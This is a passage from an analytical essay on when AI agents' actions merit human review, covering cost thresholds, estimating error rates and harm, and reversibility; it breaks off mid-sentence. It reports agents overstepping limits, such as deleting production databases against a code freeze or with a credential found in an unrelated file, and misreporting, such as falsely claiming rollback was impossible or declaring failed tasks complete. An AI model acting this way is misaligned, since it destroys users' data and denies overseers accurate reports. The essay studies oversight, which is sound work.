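The formula also gives the point at which an automated check should pass an action to a person. Solving it for p gives

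p > (c + f × w) / (d × H + f × w),

which is about 3.2% for the email and 0.065% for the deletion. Among deletions that the automated check does not flag, about 0.22% are wrong. This is still above the threshold, so a person should read those too.

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a study of AI code review, treats the threshold at which an automated check accepts or rejects code like the standard of proof for a verdict. Higher stakes should make the threshold stricter but should not change the estimated probability of an error. If a check reports a higher probability because an error would do more harm, a user who then weighs that probability against the harm counts the harm twice.

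In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) set the cost of letting a dangerous action through at 50 and the cost of escalating a safe one at 1. On 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, the policy with the lowest total cost was to escalate almost everything. These costs assume a reviewer who never makes a mistake, in which case escalating is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds 2%. If the reviewer catches only half of the dangerous actions, the threshold rises to 4%. Turan also simulated a reviewer whose catch rate falls with fatigue as reviews accumulate, and found that escalating everything became less safe than escalating only some actions. The fatigue curve was assumed rather than measured in people, but the result is a good reason not to treat the catch rate d as constant.

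### Rejecting, asking and waiting

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to guess and leave the character to a person, a choice now known as the reject option. The machine should reject a character when the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds the cost of rejection divided by the cost of an error. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same comparison to AI answers, so an answer with a 30% chance of a fault goes to review if review costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not if it costs 40%.

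This is the same as the shortcut, except that the reject option lets p differ for each item. Two emails with the same costs may deserve different treatment if the agent is sure of one address but not the other.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) accounts for reviewers who make mistakes. Suppose software reads an amount from an invoice, an error would cost $2,000, review costs $4, and 1% of amounts are still wrong after review. If reviewers were perfect, the company should review any amount that the software is less than 99.8% sure of. With the 1% error rate, the cut-off drops to 98.8%. If the software is 99% sure, review costs $4 and doesn't reduce the risk of error. The formula omits false alarms, though Lonkar notes that a fuller model may need to include errors that reviewers introduce.

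*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes both kinds of reviewer error but describes the reviewer with a single accuracy figure. With that single figure, a reviewer who catches half of the wrong actions must also block half of the sound ones. This seems a poor description of people who approve nearly every prompt, since they catch few wrong actions and block few sound ones.

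Decision theorists have a more general concept, the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Information is worth as much as it improves the decision, so it is worthless if the decision would be the same either way. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that a customer wants the trade price list, and sending the wrong list would cost $30. Sending the trade list without asking has an expected loss of $12, so the agent should ask if the question costs the user less than that. If the two lists are identical, the agent has no reason to ask, even though it is just as unsure which one the customer wants.

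In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate this value before each question. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing an illness, worth 10. Their method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best rule based on confidence alone, which doesn't account for a wrong diagnosis mattering more.

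The value of information also shows a gap in the formula for review, which compares review only with letting the action through. Without review, the best choice might be to forbid the action. If a company banned its agent from deleting data and lost only $50 for each sound deletion it blocked, the expected cost would be $49.50 per request, which is less than any arrangement in the table. A single reviewer is better than a ban only if a sound deletion is worth more than about $108, and a routine clean-up that saves a little storage may well be worth less.

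Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, considered doing nothing as well as acting and asking. It discussed LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that helped people schedule meetings. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, labels the three options act, ask and wait, and two probabilities separate them. Suppose an unwanted meeting costs the user $10, failing to schedule a wanted one costs $4, and a question costs $1. The system should wait if the chance that the user wants a meeting is below 25%, act if it is above 90%, and ask in between. If a question cost more than $2.86, the system should never ask.

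In Horvitz's work, the cost of review also depends on when the agent asks. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes him as weighing the cost of interruption and the value of a dialogue against the option of deferring. An approval prompt that would break a programmer's concentration at ten o'clock might disrupt very little at lunchtime, if the action can wait. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) treats the user's attention as a budget for the whole task, because questions that are each worth asking may be too many in total.

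### Failure, propagation and severity

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, divide expected loss into three parts:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure leads to harm × severity of the harm.

The chance of failure corresponds to p. The middle term, called propagation, depends on how automated the system is. If failures do harm exactly when the system carries them out, propagation is the chance that the system carries out a failed output. Review lowers that chance, so the catch rate is the proportion by which propagation falls.

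In their worked example, a lender's AI system handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them. Each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little oversight, 85% of failures cause harm, for an expected loss of $1,275 per application. With human review, 15% do, and the expected loss falls to $225. Review therefore reduces expected losses by $1.05 million a month and costs $100,000. In the terms used above, the catch rate is 82%, and review would break even at a catch rate of about 8%.

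Srivastava and Sah invented these figures, which leave out false alarms. Suppose the reviewers also refused 5% of the 970 applications that the system handled correctly. Each mistaken refusal would have to cost about $19,600 to cancel the gain, so including false alarms probably wouldn't change the answer.

Separating propagation from severity is useful because an unreviewed failure can still be harmless, as when a payment to a closed account bounces. In the formula for review, H has to average harmful and harmless errors together, which hides ways to reduce harm without review. A sandbox reduces propagation, and a spending cap reduces severity. Srivastava and Sah show that a fixed safety budget does the most good when the last dollar spent on preventing failures reduces expected loss as much as the last dollar spent on stopping them from spreading.

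They are less convincing when they apply this to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software update reactivated old code. They assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a propagation chance of 0.9, and infer that the update had a 98% chance of failing. But a single loss isn't enough to infer that probability, because an update with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing could have caused the same loss.

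The decomposition also assumes that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah concede that this may not hold for Knight, where heavy automation may have discouraged testing. Human review could also raise p, because a programmer who knows that a colleague will review every command may give the agent vaguer instructions. In that case the formula would overstate the value of review, because it uses the same p with and without review.

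## Estimating how often an action is wrong

The review rule depends on p, the probability that an action is wrong, and the 1% used for the database deletion was a guess. A company could estimate p from an audit of past actions, benchmark tests, the agent's stated confidence, a classifier's scores, or users' refusals and complaints. These sources can give very different numbers for the same agent because they measure different things.

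Any error rate also needs a denominator. Ten wrong emails a month is a high rate if the agent sends a hundred and a low one if it sends a million. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) complain that reports of AI failures rarely record how much people used the system, so nobody can turn the counts into rates. They suggest counting an agent's failures per tool call or per hour of work, as engineers count a self-driving car's failures per mile.

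### Auditing past actions

The most direct method is to carefully check a random sample of past actions and count the wrong ones. If an auditor finds 12 wrong emails in a random 1,000, the natural estimate of p is 1.2%. But auditors miss errors, and if this one caught only half of them, the true rate would be about 2.4%.

Rare errors need very large samples. Suppose an auditor checks n actions and finds no errors. If each action independently has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

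(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no errors, the error rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 appears because the limit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. If a reviewer checks 300 emails and finds no errors, p is below about 1% at that confidence level. Showing that p is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 emails with no errors, which would cost $150,000 to check at $5 each. A single error among the 30,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 6,300.

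For the database deletion, review was worth its cost if p was above about 1 in 1,500. To show that p is lower than that, the company would need about 4,500 deletions without an error, which would take 43 years at two a week. So if an action is rare and its errors are expensive, an audit will almost never justify dropping review, however well the agent performs.

The rule of three also assumes that errors are independent and that future actions resemble those in the sample. Thirty thousand correct emails to one customer are weak evidence about emails to another. Pan and colleagues found clustering in records of self-driving tests from 2017 to 2019. Waymo's rate of disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode, seemed to be falling slightly. But the monthly counts had twice the variance that independent events would produce, and after allowing for this, they could not distinguish the trend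 from zero.

Testers can find rare errors sooner by creating difficult conditions, such as broken tools or web pages with hidden instructions. They then have to weight the error rate in these tests by how often the conditions occur. If an agent makes a mistake in 20% of tests with a broken tool, and the tool breaks once in 1,000 actions, these mistakes add 0.02 percentage points to p.

### What benchmark scores leave out

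A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method. It costs little to run and makes agents easy to compare. But it usually measures the share of tasks an agent completes, and an agent can take many wrong actions and still reach a correct result.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software agents' own reasoning overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases, yet the agents solved 72% of tasks because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistakes. Agents that operate a computer through its screen usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks, because they got less feedback on whether a fix had worked. A good score on a coding benchmark therefore partly reflects the quality of the tests, and there is no such test for an email to a customer. Some agents also did harm during tasks that counted as solved, for instance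 by clearing files late in a long run to keep going.

The scoring can be wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, because other researchers had found flaws such as wrong answer keys in the other 24. They ran each task five times and found that agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also affected some models' results. A company that takes p from a single published score ignores this variation.

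### When an agent reports success

When an agent reports that it has finished, it is making a crude statement of confidence. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), which covers agents that make engineering designs, defines a silent failure as a case where the agent reports that it is done and its output looks valid, but the output fails at least one check. Silent failures are especially dangerous because nothing prompts a person to review the output.

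How far to trust an agent's report that it has completed a task depends heavily on the agent. In *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for computer-use agents, 80.7% of one agent's completion reports were right (64 of 331 were wrong), compared with 44.9% for a weaker agent on the same 361 tasks. The weaker agent admitted failure 142 times and the stronger one never did, so someone who relied on these reports and switched to the stronger agent would get better work but no longer be warned of failures.

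*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes harder web tasks, which researchers altered to make agents fail. Of the runs that text-based agents declared complete, between 54% and 85% had failed, depending on the model. In one failed run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the order's status. A reviewer who saw only the agents' final messages would have missed all of these failures, though ordinary browsing should produce far fewer of them.

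### Confidence as a number

An agent can also state a probability of success, which seems to be what the formula needs. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running the same model then examined the finished code and estimated the chance that it worked. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar comparison for long tasks, in which the agent stated its confidence at each step.

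| Source | Agent and moment | Average stated chance of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Codex, after finishing | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, after finishing | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, after finishing | 61% | 27% |
| *Last Step Matters* | Halfway through long tasks | 77% | 31% |

A company that relied on the stated confidence in the first row would estimate a 27% chance of failure, when the actual chance was 65%. These figures show how large the error can be, but they don't apply to newer models, which will have different gaps between stated confidence and actual success.

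An agent's estimates of its chance of success can have poor calibration or poor discrimination. Calibration means that stated chances match actual frequencies, so actions given a 90% chance of success succeed nine times in ten. Discrimination means that the agent gives higher chances to actions that succeed than to actions that fail. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its actions and always states 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help a reviewer choose which actions to check.

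Calibration is the easier of the two to fix. If an agent was right 60% of the time when it stated 90% confidence, the company can read 90% as 60% from then on. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that stated confidence is useful for ranking but can't serve as a probability until someone recalibrates it.

Recalibration cannot improve a bad ranking, and ranking has improved unevenly across models. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination, the quality of the ranking, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. On GAIA, a more open-ended test of web research and file handling, some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

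Asking the model to look for bugs before it estimates its chance of success makes it somewhat less overconfident. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, this cut the average gap between stated and actual success from 42 to 30 percentage points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude, at a little over twice the cost per task. But GPT's confidence fell almost equally for working and broken code, and ordinary recalibration would have cut its gap to one point without the extra cost. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more for broken code, which is what a reviewer wants, though with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

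Agreement between models is also weak evidence that their predictions are right. When the three models predicted success or failure before any work began, they all agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how overconfidence affects decisions. Models were offered a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could complete about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted contracts they should have declined. Similarly, if an escalation rule relies on an agent's confidence, an overconfident agent will escalate too little even when the threshold is right.

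An agent's confidence does not necessarily become more accurate as a task goes on. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident during multi-step programming tasks. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend for Claude Opus 4.5, whose average confidence estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the decline was no use for detecting failing runs.

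Training can improve an agent's estimates of its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence at each step that matched whether the whole task eventually succeeded. In a simulated household, the average calibration gap fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The agent had mostly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, which it could do from the first step. Telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task remained harder, and that ability matters more for reviewing individual actions.

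### Scores from a separate classifier

A company can instead train a separate model to estimate risk. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), researchers at Salesforce trained a simple model on features of an agent's whole run, such as how stable its steps were. On eight benchmarks, the model's estimates were better calibrated than those of strong alternatives and better at separating successes from failures. A score that depends on the whole run is useful for choosing which finished jobs to audit, but it comes too late to stop an email the agent sent halfway through.

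Classifier scores also depend on the mix of examples used in training. Developers often include many wrong actions because a classifier learns little from a set with hardly any. Suppose wrong actions make up half of the training examples but only 1% of real actions. A score of 90% then means odds of error of 9 to 1 in the training set. Before scoring, the odds of an error are 99 times lower in real use, so the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a p of about 8%. This correction requires a separate estimate of the overall error rate and assumes that wrong actions look the same in training as in use. The training labels may also be unreliable, since people disagree about which actions are risky.

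### Refusals and complaints

Every approval prompt produces a record of whether the user refused. Users refuse some sound actions and approve some wrong ones, so the refusal rate is

p × d + (1 − p) × f,

where d is the catch rate and f is the false alarm rate. Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts implies a refusal rate of 7%. If users mistakenly refuse 7% of sound actions, p could be zero. If they never refuse a sound action but catch only a tenth of the wrong ones, p is 70%. The refusal rate alone can't tell these apart.

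Complaints are even harder to interpret, because someone has to notice the error and think it worth reporting. The court cases on procedure raised the same problem, since people choose whether to appeal.

In Mathews, the two sides proposed very different error rates for decisions to stop disability benefits. Supporters of Eldridge pointed out that people who appealed to a hearing after the agency had reconsidered their case won 58.6% of the time. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this overstated the problem because it left out everyone who did not appeal. The reversal rate across all denials of benefits was 12.2%. About three quarters of those reversals came when the agency reconsidered its own decision, typically within two months. Without these, the rate was 3.3%.

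None of these figures is the true error rate. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 58.6% is too high an estimate for all decisions. The 12.2% figure treats every unappealed decision as correct. If one in ten of the decisions that stood were also wrong, the true rate would be about 21%. The 3.3% figure is the least useful estimate of p because it excludes errors that the agency corrected quickly. A quick correction reduces the harm of an error, H, but the original decision was still wrong.

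Even a reversal did not prove that the first decision was a mistake. Recipients could submit new evidence at any stage, and doctors did new examinations in 30% to 40% of appealed cases. The Court therefore treated the reversal rates as relevant but "certainly not controlling". An agent's records are similarly ambiguous, because a user who undoes an edit may have found an error or changed their mind, and only someone who looks at the edit can tell which.

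### Half a million wrong parking tickets

Chicago's parking tickets show how many errors can go uncontested. In *475,106 Mistakes*, Henricks, Poulos and colleagues (2022) compared 3.6 million tickets issued between August 2012 and May 2018 with city records. The tickets were for seven types of violation that depend on place, time or weather. A street-cleaning ticket was wrong, for example, if no cleaning was due on that street at that time. They found that 13.2% of the tickets were wrong.

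Drivers contested only about 7% of the wrong tickets. Even if hearing officers had cancelled all of those, a city that counted successful challenges would have found errors in less than 1% of tickets. In several largely Latino neighbourhoods the contest rate was only 3% or 4%, possibly because residents without legal status avoided contact with officials. Complaints may therefore be least informative about errors that affect people with the most to fear from complaining.

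The error rate varied widely by type of ticket. About 5% of tickets for expired meters downtown were wrong, compared with 37% of tickets for parking near special events. Many of the wrong meter tickets may have gone to drivers whose meters had expired outside the downtown area, where the fine was $15 lower. A company should likewise estimate p separately for emails, payments and deletions, and decide beforehand what counts as an error.

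The 13.2% is well above the 5% that Posner assumed in Van Harken, but the two rates measure different things. The audit measured how often tickets were wrong when the city issued them. Posner's figure was the chance that a hearing officer would wrongly find against a driver who had contested a ticket. Hearing officers cancel some wrong tickets, which lowers the error rate after a hearing, but drivers with wrong tickets may be more likely to ask for a hearing, which would raise it. Henricks and colleagues describe a hospital worker, Mia Wills, whom the city fined $100 for parking in a school zone during the summer holiday, when the restriction did not apply. She sent photographs and an explanation, but the hearing officer ruled against her. The city dropped the ticket only after a television station took up the case.

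If the chance of a wrong finding were actually 13.2%, and police attendance halved it, attendance would save drivers $3.63 a hearing (0.066 × the average fine of $55) instead of $1.38. That is still far less than the $70 that two hours of police time would cost at a hearing officer's wage. Attendance would be worth its cost only if each wrong finding did more than about $1,060 of harm.

The estimate of harm therefore matters more here than the error rate. As many as 22% of the wrong tickets incurred late penalties, which doubled the fine, and Henricks and colleagues linked 2,313 of them to bankruptcies. The tickets may not have caused the bankruptcies, but a few losses that large could outweigh many $55 fines.

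### From single steps to whole jobs

A small error rate per action can mean a large one per job. If each step has a 1% chance of error and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

To keep the chance of any error in a 100-step job down to 1%, the error rate per step must be about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 30,000 steps without an error, or 300 such jobs.

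This result depends heavily on whether errors are independent. With errors in 1% of steps, a hundred jobs of 100 steps contain 100 errors on average. Those errors could all fall in one job, leaving the other 99 clean, or there could be one in every job, leaving none clean. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of several agents, because agents running the same model tend to fail together.

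In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) estimated reliability and the cost of escalation from records a company may already have. They used a multinational company's purchasing log, which covers 251,734 orders and about 1.6 million events, such as receiving goods or clearing an invoice. They described each point in an order by its latest event, the type of item, a rule about checking the goods against the invoice, the sum involved, and whether a person or a computer had acted. They then counted what happened next in each situation.

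If employees took the same next step in 90% of similar situations in a log, a simple agent that always chooses that step should match them about 90% of the time. The agent hands the decision to a person if the log has fewer than 50 examples of the situation, if a large sum of money is involved, or if the next step is too unpredictable. Unpredictability is measured by entropy, where two bits is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely steps.

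With the limit at two bits, the agent could handle 72.2% of steps without a person, but only 49.6% of whole orders. With a stricter limit of 1.5 bits, it could handle 53.3% of steps but only 7.1% of whole orders. Most orders pass through the same few decision points, so sending those decisions to a person interrupts nearly every order.

To test the estimates, Pal and Bhattacharya built the agent from the earliest 80% of orders and ran it on the rest. Its predicted accuracy per step was within 3.4 percentage points of its actual accuracy on average. Multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the success rate for whole orders. At the two-bit limit, the predicted share of orders finishing without an unescalated mistake was 40.4%, but the actual share was 49.6%, because correct steps tended to occur together in routine orders.

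Their formula for the cost of an order is

(cost of an autonomous step × number of steps) + (extra cost of escalation × expected number of escalations),

plus a penalty for each mistake the agent makes alone. Moving from the 1.5-bit limit to the two-bit limit cut escalations from 3.02 to 2.26 per order, but the share of orders without an unescalated mistake fell from 55.6% to 49.6%. If each escalation costs an extra $5, the looser limit saves $3.80 an order and spoils six more orders in every hundred. It is worthwhile only if a spoiled order costs less than about $63.

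These numbers come from a simulation that counts a step as correct if it matches what employees did and assumes that a person never makes a mistake after an escalation. A real agent might find a better step than the employees did, or make a kind of mistake that no employee ever made. The log shows which parts of a process are routine enough to consider automating, but estimating p for a particular AI agent still requires watching that agent work.

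### When an estimate expires

An error probability applies only to a particular agent doing particular work with particular tools. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has sent 30,000 correct emails, and the company then installs an email program that completes addresses automatically. The model is the same, but autocompletion can now cause it to send a price list to the wrong customer. Pan and colleagues argue that whenever someone changes a prompt, model, tool or workflow, they should record the change and retest whatever it affects, because the old evidence may no longer apply.

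The agent's work can also change without anyone planning it. Users who have had good results may give the agent harder jobs, and attackers may find new places to hide instructions. In Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of their reliability work, Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals to catch unnoticed declines.

Rare errors are hard to measure before the model changes. A company that audits 200 actions a day would need 150 days to collect 30,000 clean ones, and the developer may well replace the model before then. After an update, the company could start from the old estimate and review more heavily while it collects new evidence. But 500 clean actions with the new model show only that p is below 0.6%, which is nine times the break-even error rate for the database deletion.

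## Estimating the harm of a wrong action

The review rule multiplies the error probability, p, by the harm, H, so overestimating H tenfold distorts the result as much as overestimating p tenfold. H is harder to audit than p. A company can estimate p by sampling its agent's emails and counting the wrong ones, but H depends on what happened after the wrong emails arrived, often to people outside the company.

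The harm, H, depends on the direct loss, the cost of reversing the error, how long the error goes unnoticed, how many people or systems it affects, and what it costs third parties. Suppose the wholesaler's agent emails out an old catalogue with outdated prices and delivery times. If it goes to one colleague, it wastes two minutes of their time, worth $2. Now suppose it goes to 50,000 customers, and 50 of them order from it each day until the firm notices. The firm honours the old prices and loses $20 an order, and late deliveries cost each of these customers $30 in sales. Writing a correction and answering replies costs $2,600.

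| | One colleague | 50,000 customers, noticed after a day | 50,000 customers, noticed after ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss to the firm | $0 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of reversal | $2 | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| Loss to customers | $0 | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Total harm, H | $2 | $5,100 | $27,600 |

At a 2% error rate, a reviewer who costs $6.47 per email and catches half of the errors is worth the money only if a wrong email does more than about $650 of harm. The harm from the email to a colleague is far below that, and the harm from the mass mailing is far above it. The mailing does five times as much harm if the error goes undiscovered for nine more days. If the firm ignored its customers' losses, it would estimate the ten-day harm at $12,600, less than half of the full figure.

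The harm from some errors grows the longer they continue. Knight Capital's trading loss grew by an average of nearly $10 million a minute. Srivastava and Sah consider a switch that halts trading after five minutes, which would have limited the loss to about $49 million if it grew steadily.

Companies can't rely on an agent to report the damage it causes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Deleting code can even look like a repair, because the error messages disappear too.

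### When an action is reversible

In classical planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) explains, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions would restore the initial state, whether or not anyone carries it out. In practice, an agent's action is reversible only if someone notices the error in time, the earlier state is stored, and nobody has relied on the result. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, add that whoever is responsible must be able to restore the earlier state without another person's help.

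These conditions can fail separately. Suppose the agent makes a wrong edit to a shared price list. There is a 90% chance that someone notices in time, a 95% chance that an earlier version exists, and an 80% chance that nobody has ordered from the list yet. If these are independent, the chance of a clean reversal is only 68%. The harm is then

H = v × R + (1 − v) × L,

where v is the chance of a clean reversal, R is its cost and L is the loss if it fails. With R at $20 and L at $1,000, H is about $330. A company that simply labelled the edit "reversible" would have estimated $20.

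Restoring a stored copy can also do harm. If a colleague adds a product to the price list after the agent's edit, restoring the earlier version deletes that product. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on small text files, restoring the whole file always lost the later work. Merging the versions kept it when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping changes.

An agent can sometimes compensate for an action that it can't reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. The cancellation limits the damage, but the recipient has already read the first message and may have acted on it. If the recipient is another company's purchasing agent, it could place an order within seconds. Reid and colleagues warn that failures between different organisations' agents can fall outside any one organisation's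 controls. When compensation would take more resources than it's worth, *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes the action as irreversible.

Nobody can undo a disclosure. In March 2026, a Meta engineer followed an AI agent's advice and exposed company and user data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. The exposure lasted over two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Closing the access stopped further viewing but couldn't make anyone forget what they had seen. Meta said that the data did not leave the company (Knowles, 2026, *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*), which limited the harm. A person carried out the change, so human involvement did not prevent the exposure.

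How much people can undo also depends on the database. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small AI models the same tasks on nine database systems. Cassandra saves a copy before it deletes or empties a table, and none of its 432 trials with default settings permanently lost protected records. On MySQL and SQLite, about 15% of trials did. More data might be recoverable on a real MySQL server, because the researchers had cleared a log that can help rebuild lost data.

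Estimates of how common irreversible actions are depend on whether people count the tools agents can use or the actions agents have taken. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings of 536 tools put 115 in the least reversible class, which is more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. Anthropic counted actions taken, which are mostly reading and editing files, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. The tool ratings are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant's help, only about half matched the draft, and most of the others were rated less reversible.

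### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose software lets people build apps by describing them, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent deleted it even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nothing should change, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have treated a recoverable loss as permanent.

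In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to manage the cloud systems behind DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata, he describes how the agent ran a command to destroy what he thought were duplicates. The agent was working from an old file that listed the live systems, so it deleted the course database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automated snapshots. Grigorev had seen the proposed command and thought it was logical, so he reviewed the action but missed the error. Amazon, his cloud provider, restored the database after 24 hours from a snapshot he couldn't see. He had upgraded his support contract to get a faster reply, which added about 10% to his cloud bill.

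In April 2026, an agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test environment when a credential failed. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live data and its backups. The project's written rules prohibited destructive commands, but the cloud provider, Railway, did not ask anyone to confirm the deletion.

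The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. Rental firms had customers arriving to collect cars and no record of their bookings, and he spent a day helping them rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, but too late to prevent the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday.

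Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all got their data back, but others may not be as lucky. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another deletion that month, a Railway employee said that deletions made this way were immediate and permanent. Among the cases with a known outcome in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 40% involved data that nobody could fully recover. That is probably far higher than the share for all agent errors, since people rarely report an edit they undid in seconds.

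Collections of incidents can also mix losses with demonstrations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which has 487 records, separates the two. A demonstration in which a researcher tricks an agent into leaking test data shows that a leak is possible, but not how much harm a real one would do.

### Reducing harm without review

The $20,000 harm assumed for a wrong database deletion depends partly on the company's precautions. At two deletions a week and a 1% error rate, the company would lose an average of $20,800 a year without any safeguard. Review would prevent $10,400 of that and cost about $670. If the company instead spent $1,000 a year on backups that reduced the harm of a wrong deletion to $1,000, mostly from a morning's interruption, it would prevent $19,760 of the loss. Review would then not be worth adding, because it would prevent only $5 of harm per deletion and cost $6.49.

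The backups have to work, though. If restoration failed more than about 1.6% of the time, the average harm would exceed the break-even value of about $1,300, and review would pay for itself again. At both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the action that deleted the data also deleted the backups. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which backups saved only part of the data. Grigorev now has software restore a copy of his database every night and check that it can be read.

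Kaya and colleagues also ran scripted mistakes, with no AI model involved, on four database systems. Without preparation, 68 of 80 mistakes permanently destroyed protected records, but none did when the researchers had first made the minimum backup that each system's makers describe. This was an easy test because there was no new work since the backup for a restoration to lose. In their trials with AI agents, more than half of the losses under default settings affected only a backup copy stored beside the original. Such a loss may do no immediate harm, but it makes the next mistake more harmful.

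Delayed execution gives people time to cancel an action. Its catch rate is the share of errors that someone notices before the delay ends. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours, and after the PocketOS incident the company extended the delay to deletions made by software. Crane noticed his loss within minutes, so the delay would have saved his data. The same delay would be less likely to save a table that accountants open only once a month. ClickHouse, another database system, keeps a deleted table for only eight minutes by default, which might have been too short even for Crane.

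In staging, an agent works on a test copy before anyone applies the change to the live system. This protects the live data only if the agent has no credentials for that data. PocketOS had a staging environment, but its agent found a credential that worked everywhere, including on the live system. Keeping systems separate can be very cheap. Grigorev rejected his agent's advice to keep his two projects apart because combining them would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

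Narrower permissions help when they remove the command that causes the damage. In Kaya and colleagues' trials on Valkey, agents mostly lost original records by wiping a whole database. Removing their permission to do that reduced the number of trials with such losses from 48 of 432 to none. On PostgreSQL, the number stayed at 21 under narrower permissions because agents could still delete individual rows.

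A spending limit caps the direct loss from each payment. The company also needs a daily limit, because an agent limited to $500 a payment could still lose $100,000 in 200 payments. If only two of every 200 payments would normally exceed $500, a person could approve those two and let the rest go through without review. Neither a backup nor a spending limit helps with an email that contains confidential information, so review before sending is worth more there.

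### When a few errors do most of the damage

A few errors can account for most of the harm, as may be true of the wrong Chicago parking tickets linked to bankruptcies. Statisticians call losses like this heavy-tailed. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a year, of which 1,000 are wrong. Nearly all the wrong actions cost $50, but one in 5,000 exposes a customer database and costs $2 million. The mean harm is

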